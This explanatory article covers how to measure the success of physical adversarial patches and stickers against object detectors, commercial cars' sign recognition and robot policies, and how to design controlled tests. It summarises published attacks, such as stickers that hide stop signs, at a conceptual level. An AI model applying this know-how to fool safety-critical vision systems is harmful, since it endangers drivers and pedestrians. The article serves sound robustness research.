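# How to score physical adversarial examples when the scene changes

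## Physical adversarial examples and the usual way of counting their success

A physical adversarial example is a real object altered or made so that a computer-vision model misreads a camera's view of it. Most are printed, such as stickers on a road sign, a poster that covers the whole sign, or a square of patterned card that a person holds in front of the body. Researchers build them to learn how vision systems fail under deliberate attack, which matters for cars and surveillance cameras that depend on these systems. To compare how well these objects work, researchers usually report the share of video frames in which the model was wrong. That share depends on which scenes they filmed and how often the model fails without an attack.

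### What a classifier and a detector output

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a single label, such as "stop sign". It computes a probability for every label on a fixed list and returns the most probable one. Because it always returns a label, an attack has to change which label it returns.

An object detector takes in a whole scene, which may contain several objects or none, and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for YOLOv2, a fast detector that many attack papers target. YOLOv2 lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each candidate has a position and size, a box confidence (also called objectness), which is the probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each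 of 80 classes. The software multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. Finally, non-max suppression removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one.

Whoever runs the detector sets the threshold. If a box has an objectness of 0.6 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.5, their product is 0.30. The detector keeps that box at a threshold of 0.1, which Eykholt and colleagues used for YOLOv2, but discards it at 0.4. In papers, "confidence" sometimes means objectness and sometimes a score attached to the final label.

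A detector, unlike a classifier, can return nothing. A hiding attack is meant to stop the detector from reporting an object that is there. It succeeds only if the score stays below the threshold in every candidate box for that object, because a single box at or above the threshold counts as a detection.

### From altered pixels to printed objects

The first adversarial examples for neural networks were digital. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an image that the model classified correctly until someone changed it, too slightly for a person to notice, and that the model now mislabels. Random noise causes mislabeling far less often, even when it changes the image much more. In the digital setting, the attacker gives the image file directly to the model, so the model receives every pixel as the attacker designed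 it.

An attacker who alters a physical object does not control the exact image a camera records. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists what a physical attack on a road sign has to survive. The camera's distance and angle change, as do light and weather. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. Printers get colours wrong, and a change too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for the camera's sensor. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how neighbouring colours average together and fine detail disappears as distance shrinks the pattern in the image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still lists viewpoint, scale and lighting as a key challenge, and warns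 that gains measured digitally can collapse in physical settings.

Physical attacks usually don't try to be invisible. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed against a particular model, that the attacker places on or near the target object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a small sticker designed to work in any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of the sticker on a table "toaster" with 99% confidence.

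Most patches get what robustness they have from Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker searches for a pattern that fools the model on average over many randomly altered views, instead of in one fixed picture. Formally, the search maximises the expected value of log P(y | t(x′)) over patterns x′, where t is a random transformation and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y. A further term keeps the change to the object small. For a hiding attack, the search lowers the detector's score instead. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise. The attacker chooses the transformations, and the method gives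 no guarantee for views outside them. A patch therefore works over a limited range of conditions, and only a physical test can show how wide that range is.

### The first demonstrations, 2016 to 2019

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first simple test. They printed clean and altered images on office paper, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier. With the largest alteration they tried and the crudest method of computing it, the classifier mislabelled 63.6% of the altered prints. Subtler alterations fared much worse. One method left the classifier with 1% accuracy on the digital files, but after printing and photography accuracy was back up to 60%. (They named the share of successful attacks that such a step undoes the "destruction rate".)

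Solid objects were next, in work first circulated in 2017. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs, taken from many viewpoints, as "rifle", 16 as something else wrong and 2 as a turtle. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended wrong label, in 59 of 100 photographs. It labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time.

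Road signs drew more attention. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. Others doubted that this threatened any real system. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors on the same videos and found that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They pointed out that the classifier had received images cropped closely to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws seldom fits closely. The same group had earlier reported failed attacks on a detector in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object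 Detection* (2017), and attributed the failures to the changing distance of the camera.

That doubt lasted about a year. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues produced posters and stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in most frames of a video, and later that year *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reported attacks that worked at up to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Thys and colleagues then tried to hide people, who vary far more than stop signs do. When they pasted their patch digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, the detector's recall, the share of people it found, fell to 26.46%, compared with 87.14% for a patch of random noise. Recall with no patch was 100% by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean photographs was used as the correct answers. They also printed the patch at about 40 by 40 centimetres and filmed people holding it, but they gave no numbers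 for that test and said only that the patch seemed to work quite well.

### The frequency count

When researchers quantify the results of a physical test, they usually report the number or share of frames in which the attack worked, pooled over the scenes they filmed. *Seeing isn't Believing* defines this as N_succ / N_all × 100, where N_all is the number of frames in the video and N_succ is the number in which the attack fooled the detector. Eykholt and colleagues counted in the same way. They started recording 30 feet from a stop sign covered by their poster and walked the camera toward it until the sign left the picture. Indoors this gave 236 frames, and YOLOv2 detected no stop sign in 202 of them, or 85.6%. Many papers call this figure the "attack success rate", a broader term for the share of trials that count as successes under some stated definition.

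Counting missed signs can be useful because it requires only a video and a detector, and because a car may drive through a junction after missing a sign, whatever caused the miss. But the count is misleading when readers treat it as a measure of the patch's strength, since the detector can also miss a sign for other reasons.

Suppose a detector watches an object in a room for 100 frames. It finds the object in 70 frames without a patch and in 20 with one, so the frequency count is 80%. But the detector was already missing the object in 30 frames without the patch, so about 30 of the 80 "successes" would have been misses anyway. A patch that did nothing would score 30%. The count leaves out the baseline, which is how the same model performs in the same conditions with no attack.

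Now carry the patch into a second room, where the light is better and the detector finds the bare object every time.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection, no patch | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Frames with a detection, patch present | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Frequency count | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in detections | 50 | 50 |

The patch removes 50 detections in either room, yet it looks much stronger in room A by this count. The pooled figure also depends on how many frames are filmed in each room. It is 72.5% with 300 frames from room A and 100 from room B, but 57.5% for the same patch and rooms if those numbers are reversed.

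Both problems turn up in real data. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, the classifier mislabelled 20.2% of the photographs of unaltered prints, nearly a third of the 63.6% it got wrong under attack. *Seeing isn't Believing* also tested its detector on an ordinary stop sign. The detector found the sign in every frame from 5 to 10 metres, but in only 72% at 20 to 25 metres and an angle of 60 degrees, so an attack with no effect would have scored 28% there. Averaged over four angles, the paper's hiding attack had a success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, while the detector missed the ordinary sign in about 15% and under 1% of frames respectively. Most of the apparent gain at long range could therefore come from the detector, and the paper also attributes the pattern to the detector working better up close. Its separate claim that the attack itself works better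 at wide angles has stronger support, because between 0 and 60 degrees the success rate rises by 23 points and the misses on the ordinary sign by only about 8.

An attack's score can change with the scene. Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on a second detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors. They give no matching count for an unaltered sign, so a reader can't tell how much of either figure is due to the stickers. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, a hiding attack on a stop sign scored 92.4% indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole under the sign, it scored 100% indoors and 76.6% outdoors. Even a count over a wide range of views depends on which views someone chose. Athalye and colleagues photographed their turtle while walking around it, and they were careful not to call the viewpoints random.

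The 2017 road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues did account for the baseline. It counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. That rule did not become the norm, and their own detector paper a year later used the plain count.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) objected in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* that researchers report physical attacks largely as a frequency count over a changing collection of scenes, without accounting for how well the model does when there is no attack. They called for either a more complete report or a score that includes scene changes and baseline performance, and they tried out such a score on patches meant to hide a green vase.

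Bagley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most physical tests were still qualitative or relied on a success rate over video frames that does not allow a fair comparison between patches. They ran a test on life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people at distances from 2 to 9 metres. The detector's scores for the cut-outs tended to fall as the camera moved back, even with no patch in view.

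## Deciding what counts as a success

The numerator of an attack success rate depends on the rule for what counts as a success, which the evaluator should choose before filming. Suppose a person holds up a patch and the detector draws a "person" box around only the head and shoulders. Depending on which published rule the evaluator uses, that frame could be a success for the attack, a partial success or a failure. Choosing a rule is harder when a test covers a whole drive past a road sign or a robot's whole task.

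### Scoring one picture

When an attacker wants a detector to output a particular wrong label, the evaluator can count any wrong label as a success or only the intended one. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) reported both counts for printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple. Volunteers photographed the patches in public places. Faster R-CNN detected a nonexistent object at the patch in 38% of the photographs, but reported the intended object in only 11%. For another detector, SSD, the figures were 17% and 2%.

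The team calls such a false detection a "fooling event". To qualify, a detection needs a score above 0.30 and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.10 with the patch. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. The low IoU limit keeps small false boxes that appear inside the patch. Braunegg and colleagues also threw out any box more than twice the size of the patch, because the box around a real bench overlaps with a patch lying on it. Raising the IoU limit to 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly. The shape of the card is a harder problem, because it influenced the false labels. Round patches sometimes came out as frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions or books, so some of the 38% may have little to do with the printed pattern. This problem affects the count of intended labels less.

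For hiding attacks, the evaluator has to decide how to score a poor detection. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) photographed people who held printed posters or wore patterned clothes. They recorded a success if the detector drew no box for the person, a partial success if it drew a box covering less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. All three outcomes depend on the detection threshold. For most of their detectors, Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance between missed objects and false detections on a standard set of ordinary photographs. This is a sensible precaution, because a tester who picks the threshold after seeing the attack results can change the success rate greatly.

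They also reported average precision, a standard measure of detector quality that covers all thresholds. The clothes looked more damaging by this measure than by the success rate, because the detector tended to draw several fragmentary boxes on the people it did find. Average precision counts these boxes as errors even though the person was detected.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, also criticize the usual success rate for detectors, which counts a person as hidden if no "person" box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person's true box. They point out that a self-driving car would still slow down if it detected only the top half of a pedestrian. They propose the practical attack success rate (PASR), which excludes images in which the detector finds no person to begin with. PASR is the share of the remaining images in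 which at least one person is hidden, and a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps their true box at all.

The head-and-shoulders box shows how much these rules differ. Suppose that it lies inside the person's true box, covers a third of that box, and has a score of 0.35, and that nobody else is in the picture.

| Rule | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual success rate (no box with an IoU of 0.5 or more) | Success | Success |
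| Wu and colleagues | Partial success | Success |
| PASR | Failure | Success |

PASR counts a whole image as a success if the patch hides one person, which makes it lenient in this respect, although it looks like the strictest of the three. If a patch independently hides each of five people in a street scene with a probability of 10%, 41% of such images count as successes.

Changing the scoring rule can raise or lower a patch's published score. In tests with digitally inserted patches, Cao and colleagues scored an earlier patch called T-SEA at 52.28% against the detector YOLOv3 by the usual rate, but at 36.16% by PASR. The score for a patch of random noise rose from 12.09% to 16.99%. The ranking of patches can also change. Another earlier patch, AdvTshirt, was far behind T-SEA by the usual rate, at 32.57%, but slightly ahead of it by PASR, at 39.76%. A claim that one patch is stronger than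 another therefore means little unless the scoring rule is given.

A detector can also report both the right label and the wrong one for the same object. With bus-priority traffic lights in mind, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, made a patch that changes a detector's label from "car" to "bus". They stuck the printed patch on the bonnets of two toy cars and drove them toward a camera. The patch had a success rate of 95.9%, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random colours. But in 7.5% of cases the detector reported the same toy as both a car and a bus.

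The 95.9% success rate and the 7.5% double-detection rate add up to more than 100%, so the successes must include some double detections. If success required the "car" label to disappear, the rate would be between 88.4% (if all the doubles were among the successes) and 92.5% (if as few as possible were). The difference is much larger when the patch is on the car's door, where Shapira and colleagues report 94.2% success and 33.3% double detections, so the rate for "bus" alone is between 60.9% and 66.7%. Which figure matters depends on what the traffic system does when it receives both boxes.

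### Testing whole cars

A car takes many pictures as it approaches a person or a sign, and the same number of detector errors can be harmless or dangerous depending on how they are spread out. In a small road test, Cao and colleagues therefore measured the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector missed a pedestrian wearing a patch. This run lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, with their patch and 12 frames with the best of three earlier patches.

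In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent, commercially available car models from major brands. They did not reveal which result belongs to which model. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs, including one that could read both, for a total of five pairings of car and sign.

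Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published hiding attacks, each of which had worked on detectors other than those it was computed against: the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), an attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE, by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. The three attacks, two detectors and five pairings made 30 combinations.

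They put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove past each one three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They scored each drive as a whole. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that means any time before the car passes it. For a speed limit sign, it means the moment of passing, because these cars display a new limit only then. With clean signs, every car displayed the sign on every drive.

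Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any run. The other two worked on all three runs, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for detectors that the attacks had not been computed against. One of the two successes was the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest original success rate of the three, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its designers had also reported fooling a commercial car, but it had no effect on any of these four cars.

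Poor copies probably don't explain the gap, since the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better against the detectors used in the original papers. But the 6.67% and 51.6% figures differ in both the target and the definition of success, because the older figures are mostly shares of frames and the new one is a share of drives. The slow speed may also have helped the cars by giving them far more time than usual to detect each sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

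### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the result to what they call spatial memorization. Once a car with this feature has detected a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has driven past, even if it can no longer detect the sign. To test for this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

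Memorization can't be the whole explanation. The fourth car never memorized a sign in this test, yet it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that any attack fooled does memorize signs.

Because a car that memorizes signs needs to detect a sign only once, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an approach contains k such moments and the attack works with probability p at each, independently, it works for the whole approach with probability p^k. An appearing attack, which tries to make the car see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. If it works with probability q at each moment, independently, it works at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

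Over 20 independent moments, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, of working at all of them. An appearing attack with a 5% chance at each moment has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, of working at least once. A frequency count would score these attacks at 90% and 5%.

Real moments aren't independent. The camera's view barely changes from one frame to the next, so an attack that works now will probably work a tenth of a second later. This correlation helps hiding attacks and hurts appearing attacks. If the 20 moments form four independent groups of five, and all the moments in a group share the same outcome, the attack has four chances instead of 20.

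| | Hiding, 0.9 per moment | Appearing, 0.05 per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent moments | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Four independent groups of five | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| All 20 share one outcome | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The car tests hint at which row is realistic. Two attacks succeeded in all three runs against a car that memorizes signs. Either they were almost certain to work at every moment, or their successes were strongly correlated.

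### Scoring the earlier attacks again

Few researchers can borrow a fleet of cars, so Wang and colleagues also devised two scores that estimate the effect of memorization from ordinary detector tests. They divide the distance d over which the detector normally sees the sign into n equal stretches, and measure the share of fooled frames, f_i, in each. If the car drives at speed v and needs a time t to memorize a sign, the approach contains d/(vt) moments, and each stretch accounts for d/(nvt) of them. Writing ∏ for the product over all n stretches, the scores are:

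- Hiding: SysHA = ∏ f_i^(d/(nvt))
- Appearing: SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

If an attack never works in the first of two stretches and always works in the second, the usual average is 50%. SysHA is 0% because the car reads the real sign in the first stretch, and SysAA is 100% because the car sees the fake one in the second. The paper also proves that an appearing attack never scores lower than a hiding attack with the same f_i. With five moments and a rate of 50% at each, the scores are 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing.

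The team then printed the earlier attacks, filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres and scored them in both ways. These results are for attacks tested on the same detector that the team computed them against:

| Attack | Average share of frames | Score with memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Hiding, *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |
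| Appearing, *Seeing isn't Believing* | 29.1% | 87.6% |

By the usual count, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* is three times as successful as the paper's appearing attack. When the score accounts for memorization, the appearing attack is about twice as successful as the hiding attack. The new scores can also make an improvement look pointless. Wang and colleagues found that nesting one pattern inside another, to cover both long and short distances, raised an appearing attack's per-frame success rate from 67.6% to 82.8%. Its SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at some point on nearly every approach.

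When the team tested the three hiding attacks on six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to a SysHA of 12.6%. This is much closer to the 6.67% from the real cars, and the team takes it as further evidence that memorization matters.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values, which depend heavily on t. The parked-car test showed only that one second is long enough for a car to memorize a sign, so Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* at 30 mph, their formula gives about 70% if t is one second, 50% if it is half a second and 3% if it is a tenth. The formula is least believable at the shortest times, because it multiplies the rates as if the moments were independent, and views a tenth of a second apart are almost identical.

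The success rule also sets no deadline, so an attack counts as a failure even if the car first displays the stop sign from five metres away, which is too close to stop from 30 mph. This matters for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which fooled the detector in at least 65% of frames beyond 15 metres but in only 10% to 42% of frames closer in. At 30 mph and with t set to half a second, the formula gives the attack about 2% over the full 30 metres, but about 73% over the stretch from 30 to 15 metres. A car at that speed covers the last 15 metres in little more than a second, so the 73% figure may be the better guide to the danger.

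### Success when the target is a robot

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly aimed physical attacks at robot policies, models that turn camera images into movements, and they usually judge success over a whole task. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot arm that had learned to reach for a particular object. They counted an attack as successful if the arm failed to reach its goal, and separately counted how often the arm went to the attacker's object instead. They ran 500 simulated attempts in each setting, all from starting positions where the arm could succeed without the attack. A flat patch made the arm miss its goal in 60.58% of attempts and drew it to the attacker's object in 39.90%. When the patch was at a steep angle to the camera, the two rates were 44.20% and 10.60%.

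A robot can recover from a mistake, so disturbing a few movements may achieve nothing. Lee and colleagues designed an attack only to push a robot arm's movements away from normal, without steering it anywhere in particular. The arm sometimes went wrong but recovered once the attacker's object left the camera's view, and it failed in only 15% of attempts. A hiding or appearing score that rests on memorization would be the wrong model for this robot.

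Task failure also has a baseline rate, which is often high. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the robot policy failed 23.5% of the time with no attack, 39.5% with an ordinary patch in view, and 100% with the adversarial patch. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that random patches raised failure rates. Some papers therefore report the fall in task success instead. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), the attack lowered success by 14.3% to 18.6% when the adversarial object was in view of one camera, and by 31.2% to 39.9% when it was in view of three.

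Failure rate under attack and drop in success rate can rank tasks differently by vulnerability. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot tried each of two tasks 50 times with the attack and 50 times without. Success fell from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second. The second task had a slightly higher failure rate under attack (92% against 88%), but the first had a larger drop in success rate (60 percentage points against 50).

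Even a large fall in task success may not show that an attack worked as its designer intended. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that disrupts a robot's handling of whichever object the attacker places it on, and points out that overall task failure is no evidence that the patch affects only that object. To show that, a tester would also have to check that the robot can still handle the other objects while the patch is in view.

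## Building a controlled test

In a controlled test, an evaluator films an object with and without a patch and keeps the rest of the scene the same, so that the patch is the only likely cause of a change in the detector's output. The evaluator repeats this comparison in several scene conditions, because a patch that works in one may fail in another. The standard way to plan the conditions is a factorial design, in which the evaluator lists the factors to vary, chooses a few values (called levels) for each, and films every combination.

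### Choosing what to vary

The factors that usually matter for a patch are distance, angle, light, patch placement, background and camera settings. Listing them first helps the evaluator notice any that might otherwise vary by accident.

Some of these factors, such as rotation, are really several. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, filmed an indoor scene with a cup and several other objects. Their main patch, designed to suppress detections across the whole image, still worked after a rotation of up to 40 degrees about two axes, but lost its effect beyond 20 degrees about the third. The direction of a rotation can matter too. When they tilted a smaller patch, made to hide single objects, 30 degrees one way, the detector missed the cup, but with the same tilt the other way it found the cup with an average confidence of 0.43.

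Light varies in colour as well as brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the main patch failed across a band of hues from blue to magenta. Evaluators should test lighting by changing the lamp rather than editing the image, because editing the colours on a computer did not reproduce the lamp's effect. In one example, the detector's average precision across all the objects was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation.

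The levels should span the conditions in which someone would use the patch. Two distances can show only that one is worse than the other, while three or more can also reveal a dip in the middle. A short pilot will show whether the detector finds the object without a patch at most of these levels. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether the patch hides the object. Schack and colleagues left a vase out of part of their study because the detector's average confidence in it was only 0.14 with no patch in view.

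Crossing the factors matters because they can interact. Suppose a patch hides an object in 90% of frames close up in dim light, 85% from farther away in the same light, and 80% close up in bright light. A tester who changed one factor at a time might expect about 75% from farther away in bright light. The true figure could be 10%, and only a test of that combination would show it.

The drawback is that each added factor multiplies the number of runs. Five distances, two placements and two lamps make 20 scene conditions. Three camera angles would raise that to 60, and filming each with five different patches would take 300 runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports 540 photographs of 30 patches at five light levels, three distances and a range of angles, an average of 18 photographs per patch. Five light levels and three distances already make 15 combinations,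 so 18 photographs can't cover them all at even two angles. An evaluator with little time can instead test every combination of fewer factors, though this supports a narrower claim.

### Fixing the rest and adding controls

Anything that isn't a factor should stay the same, including the camera settings, which are easy to overlook. A camera on automatic adjusts its exposure, focus and white balance to suit the scene, so a large white patch can darken the rest of the picture, including the object. Locking the settings prevents this, but it can create conditions that an ordinary camera would avoid. When Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure time and turned up the light in the room, the patch lost its effect completely once the brightest parts of the image had saturated. Locked settings are right for isolating the effect of the patch, but an evaluator interested in a particular product should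 also test with that product's normal settings.

The first control is a baseline run without the patch in each scene condition. The evaluator also needs a blank control, a plain or random patch of the same size, because the baseline can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) show how much a control can matter. They used simulated aerial images to compare adversarial decals on vehicle roofs with an ordinary decal of the same size. Of the vehicles that the four detectors found with no decal, they missed 2.9% to 6.8% with the adversarial decals and 1.1% to 4.9% with the ordinary one. For one detector, FCOS, the rates were 5.3% and 4.9%, so almost all of the apparent success came from having any decal on the roof. The paper puts the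 ordinary decal's share of the total at between half and nine tenths, but its figures for Faster R-CNN give little more than a third.

A more demanding control resembles the adversarial pattern. Wu and colleagues photographed people with no poster, a white poster, a Seurat painting, and one of the adversarial posters upside down. The upside-down poster had the same ink, colours and textures as the original but performed poorly, which suggests that the original worked because of its particular pattern and that a similar-looking one would not have.

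A blank control patch isn't always neutral. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a grey patch can cause a failure by itself, especially for models that draw tight boxes. Covering the middle of a person can shift a tight box enough to fail an IoU test, while a loose box still passes. But when Shrestha and colleagues put a grey square on the plain roof of a box truck, one model's outline of the truck became more accurate in 96% of cases. The evaluator therefore has to measure the blank control in every scene condition, just like the adversarial patch.

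### Order and recording

Conditions drift during a session as lamps warm up, daylight changes, paper curls and tripods slip. If the evaluator always films the no-patch runs first, any drift will look like an effect of the patch.

*Hard to Change Factors in a Designed Experiment* (2018), an article for the coatings industry, recommends running tests in random order whenever possible. Where full randomization is impractical, it suggests a split-plot design, which groups the runs by the factors that are hard to change. For example, if moving the object takes a long time, the evaluator can randomize the order of the distances, then randomize the order of the patches (including "no patch") at each distance. Repeating one no-patch run at the end of each group is an easy way to check for drift.

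A single photograph per condition is not enough, because cameras are noisy. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that most pixels change between consecutive captures of the same scene. Filming hundreds of frames averages out this noise but doesn't show how much the result depends on the patch's exact position. To measure that, the evaluator has to take the scene apart and set it up again.

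The evaluator should save every frame, with every box and score, so that others can apply a different threshold or success rule later. The evaluator should also record the printer, paper, lamps and camera settings. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists differences in materials, equipment, lighting and camera settings among the reasons physical attacks are hard to reproduce.

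### The vase experiment

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero wanted a test with "controlled, yet realistic variability", a phrase from their slides. The target was a green vase, and the detector was YOLOv2, which has "vase" among its classes. They fixed a sheet of Plexiglas to a table, 5 inches in front of the camera, with the vase behind it. They mounted each patch on the sheet so that every patch would be in the same place.

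| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance from the Plexiglas to the vase | 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 inches |
| Placement | Centre, slightly right of centre |
| Light | Halogen bulb, LED bulb |
| Patch | None, white paper, three adversarial patches |

The first three factors make 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 scene conditions. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero made the adversarial patches with the method of Thys and colleagues and printed them on office paper. They chose the 2-inch-square size in a pilot. They designed ImageNet (O) to lower only the objectness score, and ImageNet (CxO) and Composite (CxO) to lower the product of the class probability and objectness. Composite (CxO) also comes from a larger set of training photographs. The white patch is a square of copy paper.

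They used a black board as the background and locked the camera's exposure, focus and white balance. For each distance and placement, they set up the vase, recorded it without a patch, then put up each patch in turn. They left each patch untouched while they changed the bulb, so that its position would be the same under both lighting conditions. After letting the bulb warm up for 30 seconds, they captured 500 frames and ran the detector on each separately.

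Two details of this procedure weaken the comparison with the baseline. The no-patch runs always came first, so drift could affect the patch runs and not the baseline. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero also recorded the no-patch runs only with the vase in the centre, and reused those ten results for the second placement. The paper sometimes describes placement as the position of the patch and sometimes as that of the vase. If they moved the vase, the baseline for the second placement comes from a slightly different scene. They made 90 runs, totalling 45,000 frames, instead of the 100 runs a complete design would need.

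The distances also need careful reading because the patch stayed 5 inches from the camera while the vase moved back. On a road, a sign and its stickers move away from the camera together. Keeping the patch at a fixed distance kept it the same size in the picture, which removed the usual loss of detail, but it also made the patch cover more of the vase as the vase moved back. A 2-inch square at 5 inches blocks a region 2.4 inches wide at the nearest vase position and 10 inches wide at the farthest. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspect that this covering explains many of the misses at long range, which makes the white patch an essential part of the design.

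### From the lab to the road

The 2017 road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues had two stages. In the lab stage, they photographed a clean sign and an altered one from the same 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of 0 to 60 degrees. In the second stage, they filmed each sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving straight toward it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, because a real car would probably not process every frame. Taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

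These are the results for the stop sign. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the intended wrong label, a speed limit.

| Attack | Classifier trained on | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

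The road wasn't always harder than the lab. The last row may show no real difference, since 80% is 12 of 15 positions and one more success would have made it 87%.

In the lab, Eykholt and colleagues didn't test every angle at every distance. They tested five angles at 5 feet, but only a head-on view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The graffiti stickers worked at all seven positions at 15 feet or more, at two of three positions at 10 feet, and at one of five at 5 feet. They failed at 45 and 60 degrees, but those angles occur only at 5 feet, where the stickers also failed head-on. A reader therefore can't tell whether the angle or the short distance caused those failures.

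The lighting was also uncontrolled and ranged from indoor light to daylight. But the first classifier labeled the clean sign correctly at every lab position and in every sampled frame of the drive, so ordinary errors don't explain the successes. The study reports no test of meaningless stickers of the same size. Requiring one particular wrong label partly makes up for this, because covering part of a stop sign is unlikely to make a classifier label it as a specific speed limit so consistently.

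### Patches on a screen

Reprinting patches and asking people to hold the same pose makes a large physical test slow and inconsistent. Bagley and colleagues instead used a flat screen and a life-sized cardboard cut-out of a person, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They displayed the patches one after another on the screen at the same position, size and angle, and the cut-out kept the person's pose and clothes the same.

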